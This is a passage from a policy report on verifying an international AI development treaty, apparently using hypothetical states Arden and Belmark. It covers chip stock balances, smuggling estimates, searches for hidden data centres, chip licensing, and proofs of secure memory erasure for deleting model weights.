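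The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production as a last resort. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because of how large and complex it would need to be.

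For chips already in use, inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in.

Chips can still go missing between the factory and the data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Broadcom's shipments of one family of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s. If 1% of those chips went missing, somebody would have the equivalent of 20,000 H100s.

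A country with its own chip industry also has chips that foreign suppliers never recorded. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks fast memory. Inspectors would still need access to factories in China to count those chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest also checking customs and banking records, which might show that a country was importing far more chips than its declared sites could use but would also miss chips made at home.

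### The stock balance

With a record of supply, Arden can calculate how many chips Belmark has not explained:

unexplained chips = chips supplied − chips located − chips shown to be scrapped

Suppose sales and customs records put Belmark's total supply before signing at 1,000,000 chips, give or take 30,000. Inspectors find 950,000, and Belmark hands over the remains of 20,000 broken ones. Over the next two years, Belmark receives another 500,000 chips, and inspectors record the serial number and location of every one.

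| | At signing | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips supplied | 1,000,000 ± 30,000 | 1,500,000 ± 30,000 |
| Chips located | 950,000 | 1,450,000 |
| Chips shown to be scrapped | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Unexplained | 30,000 ± 30,000 | 30,000 ± 30,000 |

Perfect tracking of new chips does not reduce the uncertainty about old ones. Belmark could have anywhere from 0 to 60,000 hidden chips at signing, and the range is the same two years later. As a share of Belmark's supply, the error shrinks from 3% to 2%, but Belmark's ability to do a training run depends on the number of hidden chips. At the speed assumed for Belmark's chips, 30,000 would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than ten days. Arden can narrow the range by finding old chips or better sales records. Hidden chips also wear out, but Arden cannot observe this.

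Arden should insist on seeing the scrapped chips. If it took Belmark's word that another 30,000 had broken years ago, the account would balance even if those chips were running in the warehouse.

The balance could rule out a forbidden run in the warehouse only if it were accurate to within about 400 chips, the number that could complete such a run in two years.

Public figures are much less accurate than this. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's worldwide total of 20.2 million AI chips (the unit appears to be H100-equivalents, in which a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two). Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. But a verifier can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only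 15% of the chips, about 3 million, although its compilers looked only for large sites.

The total is itself an estimate. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from revenue and chip prices, because the company does not consistently publish its sales of each chip. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, after noticing that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from its "other" category. The error was as large as the whole unexplained remainder. A treaty body with access to factory records could estimate the total much more accurately, but only for the years that those records cover.

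### Smuggled chips

Export controls have already shown how hard it is to track chips after they are sold. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute. The 90% range for the number smuggled is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

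Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI adjusted this number for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling had been detected. Its middle value of 25% draws partly on evidence about tax evasion. For the Chinese market, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each. The export evidence gave a median of about 530,000 and the market evidence about 700,000.

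The two results are reasonably close, but both depend on assumptions about unobserved sales. The market estimate builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Trade statistics give some further support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons.

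For one company, imports can be roughly compared with inventory. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 or so would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, because most were newer and faster chips.

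Nobody has proved where Megaspeed's chips went. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some inspections of shipments were blocked, and that the Justice Department is also investigating. Huang conceded that smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that he attributed this to a "very complicated" supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who then sell the machines to data centres and cloud companies.

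If China wanted a treaty, it could declare the chips smuggled into the country, since Epoch AI notes that selling them there is legal. But a verifier would struggle to check that declaration against export records, which may list the same chips as being in Malaysia, so the country totals could be wrong even if the worldwide total was right.

### Searching for the building

Satellite imagery is good for finding large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, which requires cooling towers or large chiller plants, but the chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would stand out. They also cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample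 but missed the four smaller ones.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a site with 100 fits into a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of the data centres in that analysis were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that a verifier could not rule it out with full confidence.

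Electricity records can reveal a heavy load that hardly varies between day and night, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 such mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. A small site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as an ordinary mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. A verifier also needs the utility to cooperate, or spies who can get its data.

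In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude that a rich state could probably train a frontier model on the seabed but would find it much easier to disguise a site on land. One reason is the need for maintenance. During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had an unexpected interruption about every three hours.

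Teague and colleagues also found that an underwater site would be easiest to detect during construction, because perhaps only 20–30 ships in the world can lay the power cables it would need. A site finished before the treaty would already be past this stage. Belmark's warehouse could likewise have received its chips and cooling equipment years before Arden began looking, so Arden should search old satellite images as well as new ones.

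Inspections can settle a suspicion quickly, because an inspector inside the warehouse could see whether it held servers. They are much less useful when Arden has no particular site in mind. If Belmark has 100,000 buildings large enough for 500 chips and Arden visits 200 a year at random, Arden's chance of picking the warehouse is 0.2% a year. An agreement would therefore need challenge inspections, in which Arden names a site and Belmark has to open it at short notice. The Soviet Union feared in the test-ban talks that inspections would be used for spying, and Belmark may fear the same.

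### Asking people who know

Even a well-disguised warehouse needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom could report it. Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting and paying people who report violations, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds received $83 million between them.

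Whistleblowing is most promising at large sites. If each of 500 workers independently had a 1% chance of reporting the warehouse during the treaty, the sampling formula gives a more than 99% chance that at least one would. With 50 workers, the chance would be about 40%. The true chance could be much lower, since Belmark would choose loyal workers and they might all fear the same punishment.

Because a government may also prevent its workers from contacting a verifier, Wasil and colleagues propose regular in-person interviews. If everyone in a certain job must attend, a worker who reveals something does not stand out. The verifier still has to know whom to invite, though, and the staff of an undeclared site will not be on any list. Some proposals would track where leading AI researchers work, because a secret project would have to recruit from a fairly small group. Baker and colleagues note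 that the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can recruit agents, intercept messages and break into computers without Belmark's permission. They might find a warehouse that inventories and satellites would miss. But other countries cannot easily check an agency's findings. Arden may be unwilling to publish evidence that would expose a spy, and Belmark could dismiss any evidence Arden did publish as invented. Arden could instead use the information to choose a site for a challenge inspection, so that the public evidence came from the inspectors.

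All these methods work less well on smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that such sites employ fewer people, generate fewer permits and sales records, and are harder to see from above.

### What hidden chips could train

Nobody knows how many chips would escape a serious search. One of the MIRI researchers who have proposed a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence offers a personal guess of between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, with no calculation behind it. The million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for are not directly comparable, because they relied on public information, without any site inspections.

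As a first illustration of the guess, 100,000 H100s running for six months at 40% of their rated speed could do about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, twenty times as much as the 5,000 unexplained chips in the earlier calculation. They would draw roughly 140 megawatts. Teague and colleagues estimate about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 for the whole system, including servers and network equipment.

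| Hidden H100-equivalents | Training in six months | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (low end of the guess) | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 14 megawatts | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 140 megawatts | 3 days |
| 500,000 (high end) | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 700 megawatts | 14 hours |

Even the low end, 10,000 hidden H100s, is enough to train a serious model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, so the hidden chips could match GPT-5's training compute in a little over six months. The latest models take more compute. If GPT-6 Astra used 100,000 chips for up to six months, as Fithian thinks likely, and those chips were no faster than H100s, its training took up to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 10,000 hidden chips would need almost five years to match that, and longer if the real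 run used newer, faster chips.

At the high end, a cheater could do five runs of that size in six months. According to Epoch AI, xAI, a leading American AI company, had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 500,000 would be about three-quarters of a major developer's stock. A single site holding all 500,000 would use more power than the largest American cryptocurrency mine. A 14-megawatt site would be far less unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and factories use that much power too.

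### Smaller sites and better algorithms

A cheater could spread undeclared chips across several sites. Rahman concludes from simulations that a developer could divide even very large training runs among sites too small to reach any proposed monitoring threshold, though at a higher cost. This is an extrapolation, since the largest published run of a similar kind used only about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Harack and colleagues make the same pessimistic assumption in designing their checks, and conclude that verifiers would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

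MIRI's proposed treaty requires owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. In response to the simulations, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) also proposes requiring registration above a certain amount of fast memory. MIRI's researchers expect this to nearly double the cost of a hidden frontier-scale run and force the cheater to use five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit each site, so many more people could report the run.

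Spreading the chips across more sites makes each site harder to find but gives the verifier more chances to find one. If Belmark divided 100,000 chips among 100 sites, each would use about 1.4 megawatts, well below the range in which satellites are reliable. But if Arden had an independent 3% chance of discovering each site, it would have a 95% chance of discovering at least one. Investigators could then look for other sites with the same suppliers or staff. The calculation fails if the same gap in inspections hides many sites, for example if all of them are in a region that inspectors cannot visit.

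Some of the sites could be in other countries. If Belmark had chips in a state outside the treaty, its own stock balance might look perfect, and Arden would have no right to inspect the buildings. Only the worldwide balance would show that chips were missing, and it would not show who was using them.

Better algorithms help a cheater wherever the chips are, because they reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Rahman cites an estimate that training methods are becoming about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, two years from now 10,000 hidden chips could do what would take 90,000 today. Rahman assumes that under a treaty that restricted research, efficiency would improve by 50% a year, which would make the 10,000 chips equivalent to 22,500 after two years. Arden would therefore have to keep lowering the number of hidden chips it could tolerate, even if Belmark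 never acquired another.

### Optimists and sceptics

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations require less compute, the search for hidden capacity will be the first part of verification to fail. Inspectors can still examine known chips however low the limit is, but hidden sites can be smaller and so harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. They still do not recommend concentrating research on detection, because progress may be easier elsewhere.

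AI Frontiers is much more hopeful, and expects inspectors who can question staff and examine hardware to make unapproved training about as hard to hide as an aeroplane taking off in front of a control tower. That comparison fits laboratories and data centres that the inspectors already know about. A secret site would have no inspectors, although those at a declared company might notice if its engineers or chips began to disappear. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a distributed frontier training run secret, given the initial search for chips, challenge inspections and the number of potential whistleblowers.

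Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different size of violation in mind. If a treaty aims to prevent runs larger than today's frontier, the verifier has to find concentrations of around 100,000 chips, and the optimists have good reasons to expect success, particularly at sites built after signing. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a few hundred chips could reach it in two years, and no published method could reliably find them in a country that wanted to hide them. The sceptics are therefore right about claim D for the treaty between Arden and Belmark. Arden could reasonably believe that Belmark has no secret frontier project, but it could not show that the warehouse is empty.

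### South Africa's nuclear declaration

Inspectors have checked a whole country's declaration for completeness before. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and took them apart in 1990 and 1991, as it prepared to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In autumn 1991 it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities. The list included the highly enriched uranium from the weapons, but the government did not admit until March 1993 that the weapons had existed.

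The IAEA had to establish whether South Africa had declared all the uranium it had ever enriched. Inspectors used operating records to calculate how much weapons-grade material the country's pilot enrichment plant could have produced, and compared this with the declared stock. Their early calculations did not match the declaration. They then went through the plant's records in detail with South African staff and concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have made. The government also let them visit sites it had not listed. In September 1993, the IAEA reported that it had found no indication that the inventory was incomplete, which is a weaker claim than saying it was complete.

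The check in South Africa was a stock balance, and conditions for it were unusually good. The weapons material came from a single plant whose production records had survived, although the government had destroyed many documents about the weapons themselves. South Africa had also abandoned its programme and wanted the world to believe that it had.

A verifier of AI chips would have some advantages over the IAEA. Chips can be counted individually and can carry serial numbers, and for most countries, foreign companies that the prover does not control hold the production records. But the chips belong to many private owners and pass through several sellers. Arden would also be asking Belmark to account for chips that are mostly still in use and earning money, whereas South Africa was accounting for a programme it had given up.

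### Chips that need permission

Arden would not have to find every hidden chip if hidden chips stopped working. Koopmanschap and Barten list offline licensing among the proposed controls on hardware. In general terms, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity and builds in a way to recognise the licensing body's digital signature.
2. The body issues a signed licence that allows one particular chip to do a fixed amount of work.
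3. The chip checks the signature, keeps count of its work and stops when it has used up the licence.
4. Before the body renews the licence, the owner has to show inspectors where the chip is.

The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can deliver the licence as a file. If Belmark moved licensed chips to the warehouse, it could use them only until their licences ran out. Licences for 30 days of use would let 10,000 hidden H100s just reach 10²⁵ FLOP, while licences for a week would limit them to about 2.4 × 10²⁴.

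A less drastic option is to verify a chip's location. Rahman describes a method in which servers at known places send the chip a message and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate that the company would deploy tracking software called Fleet Intelligence to curb smuggling, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Tracking can show that a chip has gone missing but, unlike a lock, would not make it useless.

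Both methods depend on secrets that a state would want to steal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location. Anyone who stole the key that signs licences could authorise any number of hidden chips. Belmark would also have years to look for flaws in the chips in its own laboratories. Baker and colleagues say that security features on chips still face unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust. They add that owners may have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

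Locked chips, like the inference-only chips in the October proposal, would do nothing about chips already sold without the feature. The 30,000 unexplained chips in Belmark's stock balance would keep working. A licence also would not show what a chip was doing, so Arden would still have to check the work of every licensed chip.

Belmark would worry that the licensing body could switch off its hospitals' AI services during a dispute. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If both states had to consent to every licence renewal, Arden could shut down Belmark's chips by withholding consent until their licences expired. If either state could renew alone, Belmark could license the chips in its warehouse. A majority vote among several states would avoid both problems, provided that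 neither Arden nor Belmark controlled the majority.

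## Proving that a machine's memory has been erased

To check Claim E, that Belmark has deleted Heron, Arden needs a different method, because counting or licensing chips does not reveal stored weights. Arden can start with the machines that ran Heron, since it knows where they are. Searching them for the file would prove little, because Belmark controls the software that lists the files and could have encrypted the weights or stored them in scattered pieces.

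Arden can fill the memory with other data. Suppose one of Belmark's servers can hold 2 terabytes, and Arden sends it 2 terabytes of random data. If the server can return all of it, there was no room left for Heron. Arden can therefore show that Heron is absent from the server by checking that the random data are present. Computer scientists call this kind of test a proof of secure erasure.

The data have to be random because Belmark could compress anything with a pattern and use the space it saved. It can save almost no space with random data. If Belmark holds back just 100 bits, the rest of the memory has 2¹⁰⁰ times fewer possible states than the number of strings Arden might have sent. The server's chance of returning the right string is then at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

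### From sensors to short seeds

The idea of proving erasure comes from research on small wireless sensors infected with malicious software. Earlier methods checked a sensor's memory for changes, but attackers had found ways to fool several of them. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed making sure that no malicious code could remain, instead of searching for it. The verifier would fill the sensor's memory with random data, check that the data were there, and then install clean software.

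In the simplest version of Perito and Tsudik's protocol, the sensor sends all the random data back. This is secure however much computing power a cheating sensor has, but slow. To shorten the reply, the sensor can instead return a short code calculated from all the data using a secret key, which is the last part of the data to arrive. The sensor cannot start the calculation until it has the key, so it has to keep everything until then. With an ordinary hash, a cheating sensor could calculate the code as the data arrived and discard each piece.

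On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data to fill it took about 59 seconds, and calculating the code took 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the function. To save time, the verifier could check a random tenth of the memory. If a cheating device had failed to store 1% of the blocks, this check would catch it about 99.4% of the time by the paper's formula, although the paper gives the figure as 99.94%.

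The proof works only if the verifier knows how much memory the sensor has and nobody has modified the hardware. The sensor also must not communicate with anyone except the verifier, because a helper could store the data meant to fill the sensor's memory. Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the sensor's radio.

Sending enough data to fill the memory is impractical for big machines. In *One-time Computable and Uncomputable Functions*, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs (2010) found functions that a machine can compute with a certain amount of memory but not with slightly less. The verifier can then send a short seed, and the machine has to use its whole memory to compute the answer.

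Their method, published in 2011, requires work that grows with the square of the memory size. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) used it to erase 8 kilobytes in 1.7 seconds on a small modern chip. At that rate of growth, the same chip would need more than 3,000 years to erase 2 gigabytes. A protocol from 2014 needs far less work, but guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

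All these protocols required the device to be cut off from outside help. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, questioned whether this was necessary. If the verifier times each reply, a distant helper cannot answer for the device, because the round trip takes too long. But his paper gave no limit on a cheat's chance of success. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, pointed out that a cheat could discard stored data that no future question would reach. They designed the first protocols that tolerate a distant helper and have a proven limit on the chance that cheating succeeds.

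### Seed, fill and timeout

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes how the engineering company Amodo Design adapted one of these protocols for AI servers in 2026. Applied to Belmark's server, it works as follows:

1. Arden sends a short random seed.
2. The server uses the seed to compute a long series of values, called labels. Each label is a hash that depends on earlier labels.
3. The server writes labels into its memory until the memory is full, overwriting whatever was there.
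4. Arden asks for the label at a random location and starts a timer.
5. The server has to return the right label before the time runs out. Arden repeats the question for many other locations.

The label at position n is

L(n) = H(n ∘ L(p₁) ∘ … ∘ L(pₖ))

Here the seed fixes the hash function H, p₁ to pₖ are the earlier positions that feed into position n, and ∘ joins strings as before. Nobody can compute a label without first computing all the labels that lead to it. Arden computes the correct answers on its own computer, which requires only the labels Arden plans to ask for and those that lead to them.

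The short seed gives Belmark a new way to cheat. Every label follows from the seed, so Belmark could keep the seed, delete some of the labels to make room for Heron, and recompute any label Arden asked for. To prevent this, the timeout has to be long enough for an honest server to look up a label but too short for a cheating one to recompute it.

Some labels are easy to rebuild, such as the first, which takes a single hash. The server therefore computes many labels only as intermediate steps, overwrites them as it goes, and keeps those that are hard to rebuild. Bursuc and colleagues arranged the links between labels so that a server can't cheat by choosing carefully which labels to store. If it stores fewer labels than required, it will be missing at least that many hard labels, and each will take a long chain of hashes to rebuild.

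If q is the number of hashes a cheat can do before the timeout and γ is the number it needs to rebuild a missing label, the protocol is secure only if q < γ. Amodo assumed a timeout of 1 millisecond. Its server's main processor did 40.9 million hashes a second, which gives

q = 40.9 million × 0.001 = 40,900

The construction needs γ to be a power of two, and the next one up is 2¹⁶, or 65,536. With that value, a cheating machine would need about 1.6 milliseconds to rebuild a label, so it would answer too late. If q were larger than γ, the machine could rebuild every missing label in time, and even perfect answers would prove nothing about what was in its memory.

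A processor that hashed 1.6 times as fast would defeat the test, so Arden should base q on the fastest hardware that Belmark could have connected to the memory. Extra processors would not speed up the chain, because each hash needs the result of the one before. A larger γ gives more protection but requires more scaffolding, which slows the wipe.

### How many questions to ask

Bursuc and colleagues give the example of a device with 100 kilobytes of memory, 6 of which hold malicious software. The remaining memory can store 94% of the labels, so the device can answer a random question 94% of the time. The chance that it can answer 112 random questions in a row is below 1 in 1,000 (0.94¹¹²).

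If Heron takes up 400 gigabytes, it needs a fifth of the 2-terabyte server, and 31 questions are enough for the same confidence. Belmark could also spread Heron over 100 servers, with 4 gigabytes on each. Each server would then have 99.8% of its labels, and Arden would need about 3,500 questions in total. Arden could ask each server only 35 of them, because a single wrong answer from any server exposes the cheating. At 1 millisecond a question, this takes about 35 milliseconds per server.

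These figures assume a cheat that never guesses. Bursuc and colleagues also proved a much weaker limit that covers cheats of any kind. For a 2-terabyte server with 32-byte labels and Amodo's value of q, it guarantees nothing about a cheat that holds back less than about 20% of the memory, which is enough room for Heron. They attribute the gap to their method of proof and leave closing it to future work. Until someone closes it, Arden has to assume that guessing would not help Belmark much.

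Allowing retries would also weaken the test. An honest server may miss a deadline because of a network delay or a faulty memory chip, and the obvious remedy is to wipe it again. But if a cheat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing and Arden allows ten attempts, the chance rises to about 1 in 100. Arden can offset this by asking more questions in each attempt.

### Amodo's measurements

Researchers had tested erasure protocols mainly on tiny devices. In the first side-by-side comparison, Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols on three small chips, erasing at most 8 kilobytes at a time. With the best settings for each chip, the protocols took about 1 to 31 seconds.

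In its first test, Amodo wiped an attached solid-state drive and more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of memory on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. That was over 200,000 times as much memory as in those experiments. The main difficulty was that the erasure program needs an operating system, which itself takes up memory, and the computer crashed if the program overwrote the wrong part. The engineers built a stripped-down version of Linux without even a display driver, loaded it over the network, and put the erasure program in its core.

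AI servers have far more memory, so computing the labels that are later discarded takes much longer. Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) requires 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each. If the server calculates them as one structure, it has to compute about 2,000 labels for each one it keeps, which would take 61 hours at the measured speed. Amodo instead divided the memory into chunks of 65,536 labels. By samdorey's scaling rule, this reduces the number of discarded labels to about a quarter, and the processor can work on many chunks at once.

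The engineers also used different hash functions for the main processor and the AI chip, choosing for each a function it could compute quickly. This makes it harder for Belmark to use the AI chip to rebuild labels missing from the main memory, or vice versa.

Amodo estimated from tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips that wiping the working memory of a GB200 compute tray would take about 43 minutes (2,565 seconds). A tray is a shelf of newer Nvidia chips in a rack. Its working memory includes the fast memory beside the AI chips and the main processors' memory, but not the disks.

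Disks are much slower. Amodo filled a 1-terabyte solid-state drive advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second, which would take about four minutes at that speed. The drive sustained the speed for only the first 12 gibibytes, then slowed to between 70 and 180 mebibytes a second, so filling it took about 1 hour 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would need about 24 hours if it filled one drive after another. Writing to several drives at once might be much faster, but Amodo had yet to test this.

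| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory wiped on a Raspberry Pi 5 | More than 1,900 MB of 2 GB | Measured |
| Hashing speed of the server's main processor | 40.9 million a second | Measured |
| Time to fill a 1 TB drive | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured on one drive |
| Time allowed for each answer | 1 millisecond | Assumed |
| Time to wipe a GB200 tray's working memory | About 43 minutes | Extrapolated from H200 tests |
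| Time to wipe 15 TB of disk | About 24 hours | Extrapolated from one drive |
| Memory that a wipe cannot reach | Less than 1 GiB | Target |

These numbers replace the wipe times in the first version of the post, which were wrong because that version left out part of the requirement to keep only labels that are hard to rebuild. The mistake shows how easily an insecure wipe can look faster than a secure one, because a server that fills its memory with easily rebuilt labels still gives all the right answers.

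Sending random data over the network, as Perito and Tsudik did, would avoid the scaffolding. Amodo estimates that a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours to deliver the 500 terabytes needed for a whole rack. The disks might not be able to write the data that fast.

Wipes could also help with claim C. One proposal for making bandwidth limits effective was to wipe servers every few minutes, so that a covert training run would keep losing its progress. A wipe that takes 43 minutes is far too slow for that. Wiping the working memory once a day would take about 3% of the server's time, but would leave a covert run almost a day to make progress and send out the results. The disks would also need to be wiped, because the run could otherwise save a checkpoint there.

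### Keeping memory full to prove idleness

A wipe shows what a machine's memory held at one moment. A research note posted online discusses whether a verifier could use the same idea to show that a machine computed nothing for a whole period. Any substantial computation needs memory, so a machine that keeps its memory full of the verifier's data has little room to do anything else.

In the simplest version, Arden fills 99% of the memory with random bits at the start of the period and asks for them back at the end. Belmark could still use the full memory as workspace and then restore the random bits, which computer scientists call catalytic computation. The note assumes that this would let Belmark do little more than it could with the free 1% alone, but the argument for this rests partly on unproved conjectures and one expert's judgement.

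A second version checks the memory continually:

1. Arden sends a 100-bit seed, and the machine expands it into a fill that is deliberately slow to compute.
2. Arden then sends a new 100-bit string as often as the connection allows.
3. The machine expands each new string to the length of the memory, combines it with the whole fill, and returns a single bit.
4. Arden reports a breach if an answer is wrong or takes more than twice as long as an honest machine would need.

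A machine that had discarded more than a small share of the fill would have to rebuild it, and under the note's settings that would take at least five times as long as the deadline allows. A guess would be right half the time, but the chance of guessing 20 in a row correctly is about one in a million. Because the questions come one after another, answering them takes all of a machine's time, so a dishonest machine can't do other work in between.

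This works in theory for a machine with one processor and one memory. But a real server could move part of the fill to a disk and fetch it when needed, or give some of the arithmetic to its main processor. The note roughly estimates that a disk could return 1 gigabyte, about 1% of an H100's memory, in a tenth of a second, so the deadline would have to be shorter than that to catch a server that had moved this much. The note calls the protection against using the main processor "fairly dicey" and does not cover several AI chips working together.

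Nobody has tried the scheme on an H100, and the note says it probably contains major errors. It also questions whether the problem is worth solving, since a verifier could have the chips switched off instead. Switching off Belmark's idle chips would be simpler and would waste no power. The scheme would be more valuable if it could allow approved inference and nothing else. The note sketches a version for arbitrary computations, but it depends on a method of scrambling programs that is far too slow to use.

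### Machines next door

The protocol of Bursuc and colleagues assumes that any helper is far away, but in a data centre the helper may be in the next rack. Cankaya puts the time to read a server's own memory at 70 to 200 nanoseconds, and the time to fetch data from a neighbouring server's memory at 1 to 2 microseconds. With a timeout of 1 millisecond, a cheating server could make at least 500 such fetches before it had to answer. Amodo's timeout prevents a server from rebuilding missing labels, but the server could still fetch them from a neighbour that had stored them.

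A much shorter timeout might expose the neighbour. Cankaya calculates that a well-tuned measuring device close to the server could detect the extra microsecond, but knows of no demonstration that this method can tell two servers' memories apart. The alternatives are to disconnect the server during the test or to simultaneously wipe every machine it can reach, filling them with Arden's data so that they have no room for any other data.

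Wiping connected servers one at a time would not work, because Belmark could move Heron to the second server while Arden wiped the first, then move it back. Belmark could do the same with two disks in one server, so the server has to fill all its memory and disks before Arden asks the first question, and Arden has to choose unpredictably which of them to ask about.

Wiping the whole cluster at once would interrupt the service to Belmark's hospitals, for about 43 minutes if the cluster had no disks and performed as Amodo estimates. To avoid this, Arden could wipe the cluster in groups, but each clean group would have to stay disconnected from the groups not yet wiped. A clean group could serve hospitals in the meantime if Arden controlled what Belmark loaded onto it.

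### Memory that the wipe does not reach

Some memory can't be wiped because the erasure program runs in it. Bursuc and colleagues' prototype takes up only 3.4 kilobytes, but an AI server also needs an operating system and drivers for its chips, and Amodo hopes to get the total below 1 gibibyte. That is too little to hold Heron, but about 400 servers with that much unwiped memory could together hold all 400 gigabytes of the model. Arden therefore has to add up the unwiped memory across the cluster and compare the total with the size of the smallest useful version of Heron, since Belmark could shrink the model by storing each weight less precisely.

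Other parts of a data centre have memory too. Network switches store data while passing it on, and samdorey lists wiping them as future work. Many components contain firmware, permanent software with its own storage. Solid-state drives have spare cells to replace those that wear out, and the server normally cannot write to the spares directly. If 15 terabytes of drives had 7% more capacity than they reported, the extra terabyte could hold two copies of Heron. Cankaya lists this leftover capacity among the open questions.

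The test also cannot detect memory that Arden does not know about. If Belmark had soldered extra memory chips into a server, it could fill the declared memory with labels, answer every question in time, and keep Heron in the extra chips. Perito and Tsudik note that no software-only check can succeed against modified hardware. Inspectors would have to open a sample of the servers and compare them with the manufacturer's design.

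Even where the wipe reaches, it may leave physical traces from which a laboratory might recover some of what a drive once held. Bursuc and colleagues and Gil-Pons and colleagues both distinguish proofs of erasure from data destruction, which aims to defeat advanced forensic methods. If Arden worries about such recovery, it can ask Belmark to destroy the drives in front of inspectors, which would also save the 24 hours.

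### What a wipe shows about a model

If Belmark's server passes, and Arden has ruled out outside help and hidden hardware, Arden knows that the tested memory had no room for Heron. This is a stronger result than any search for the file could give, because the test does not depend on recognising the weights, however well Belmark disguised them.

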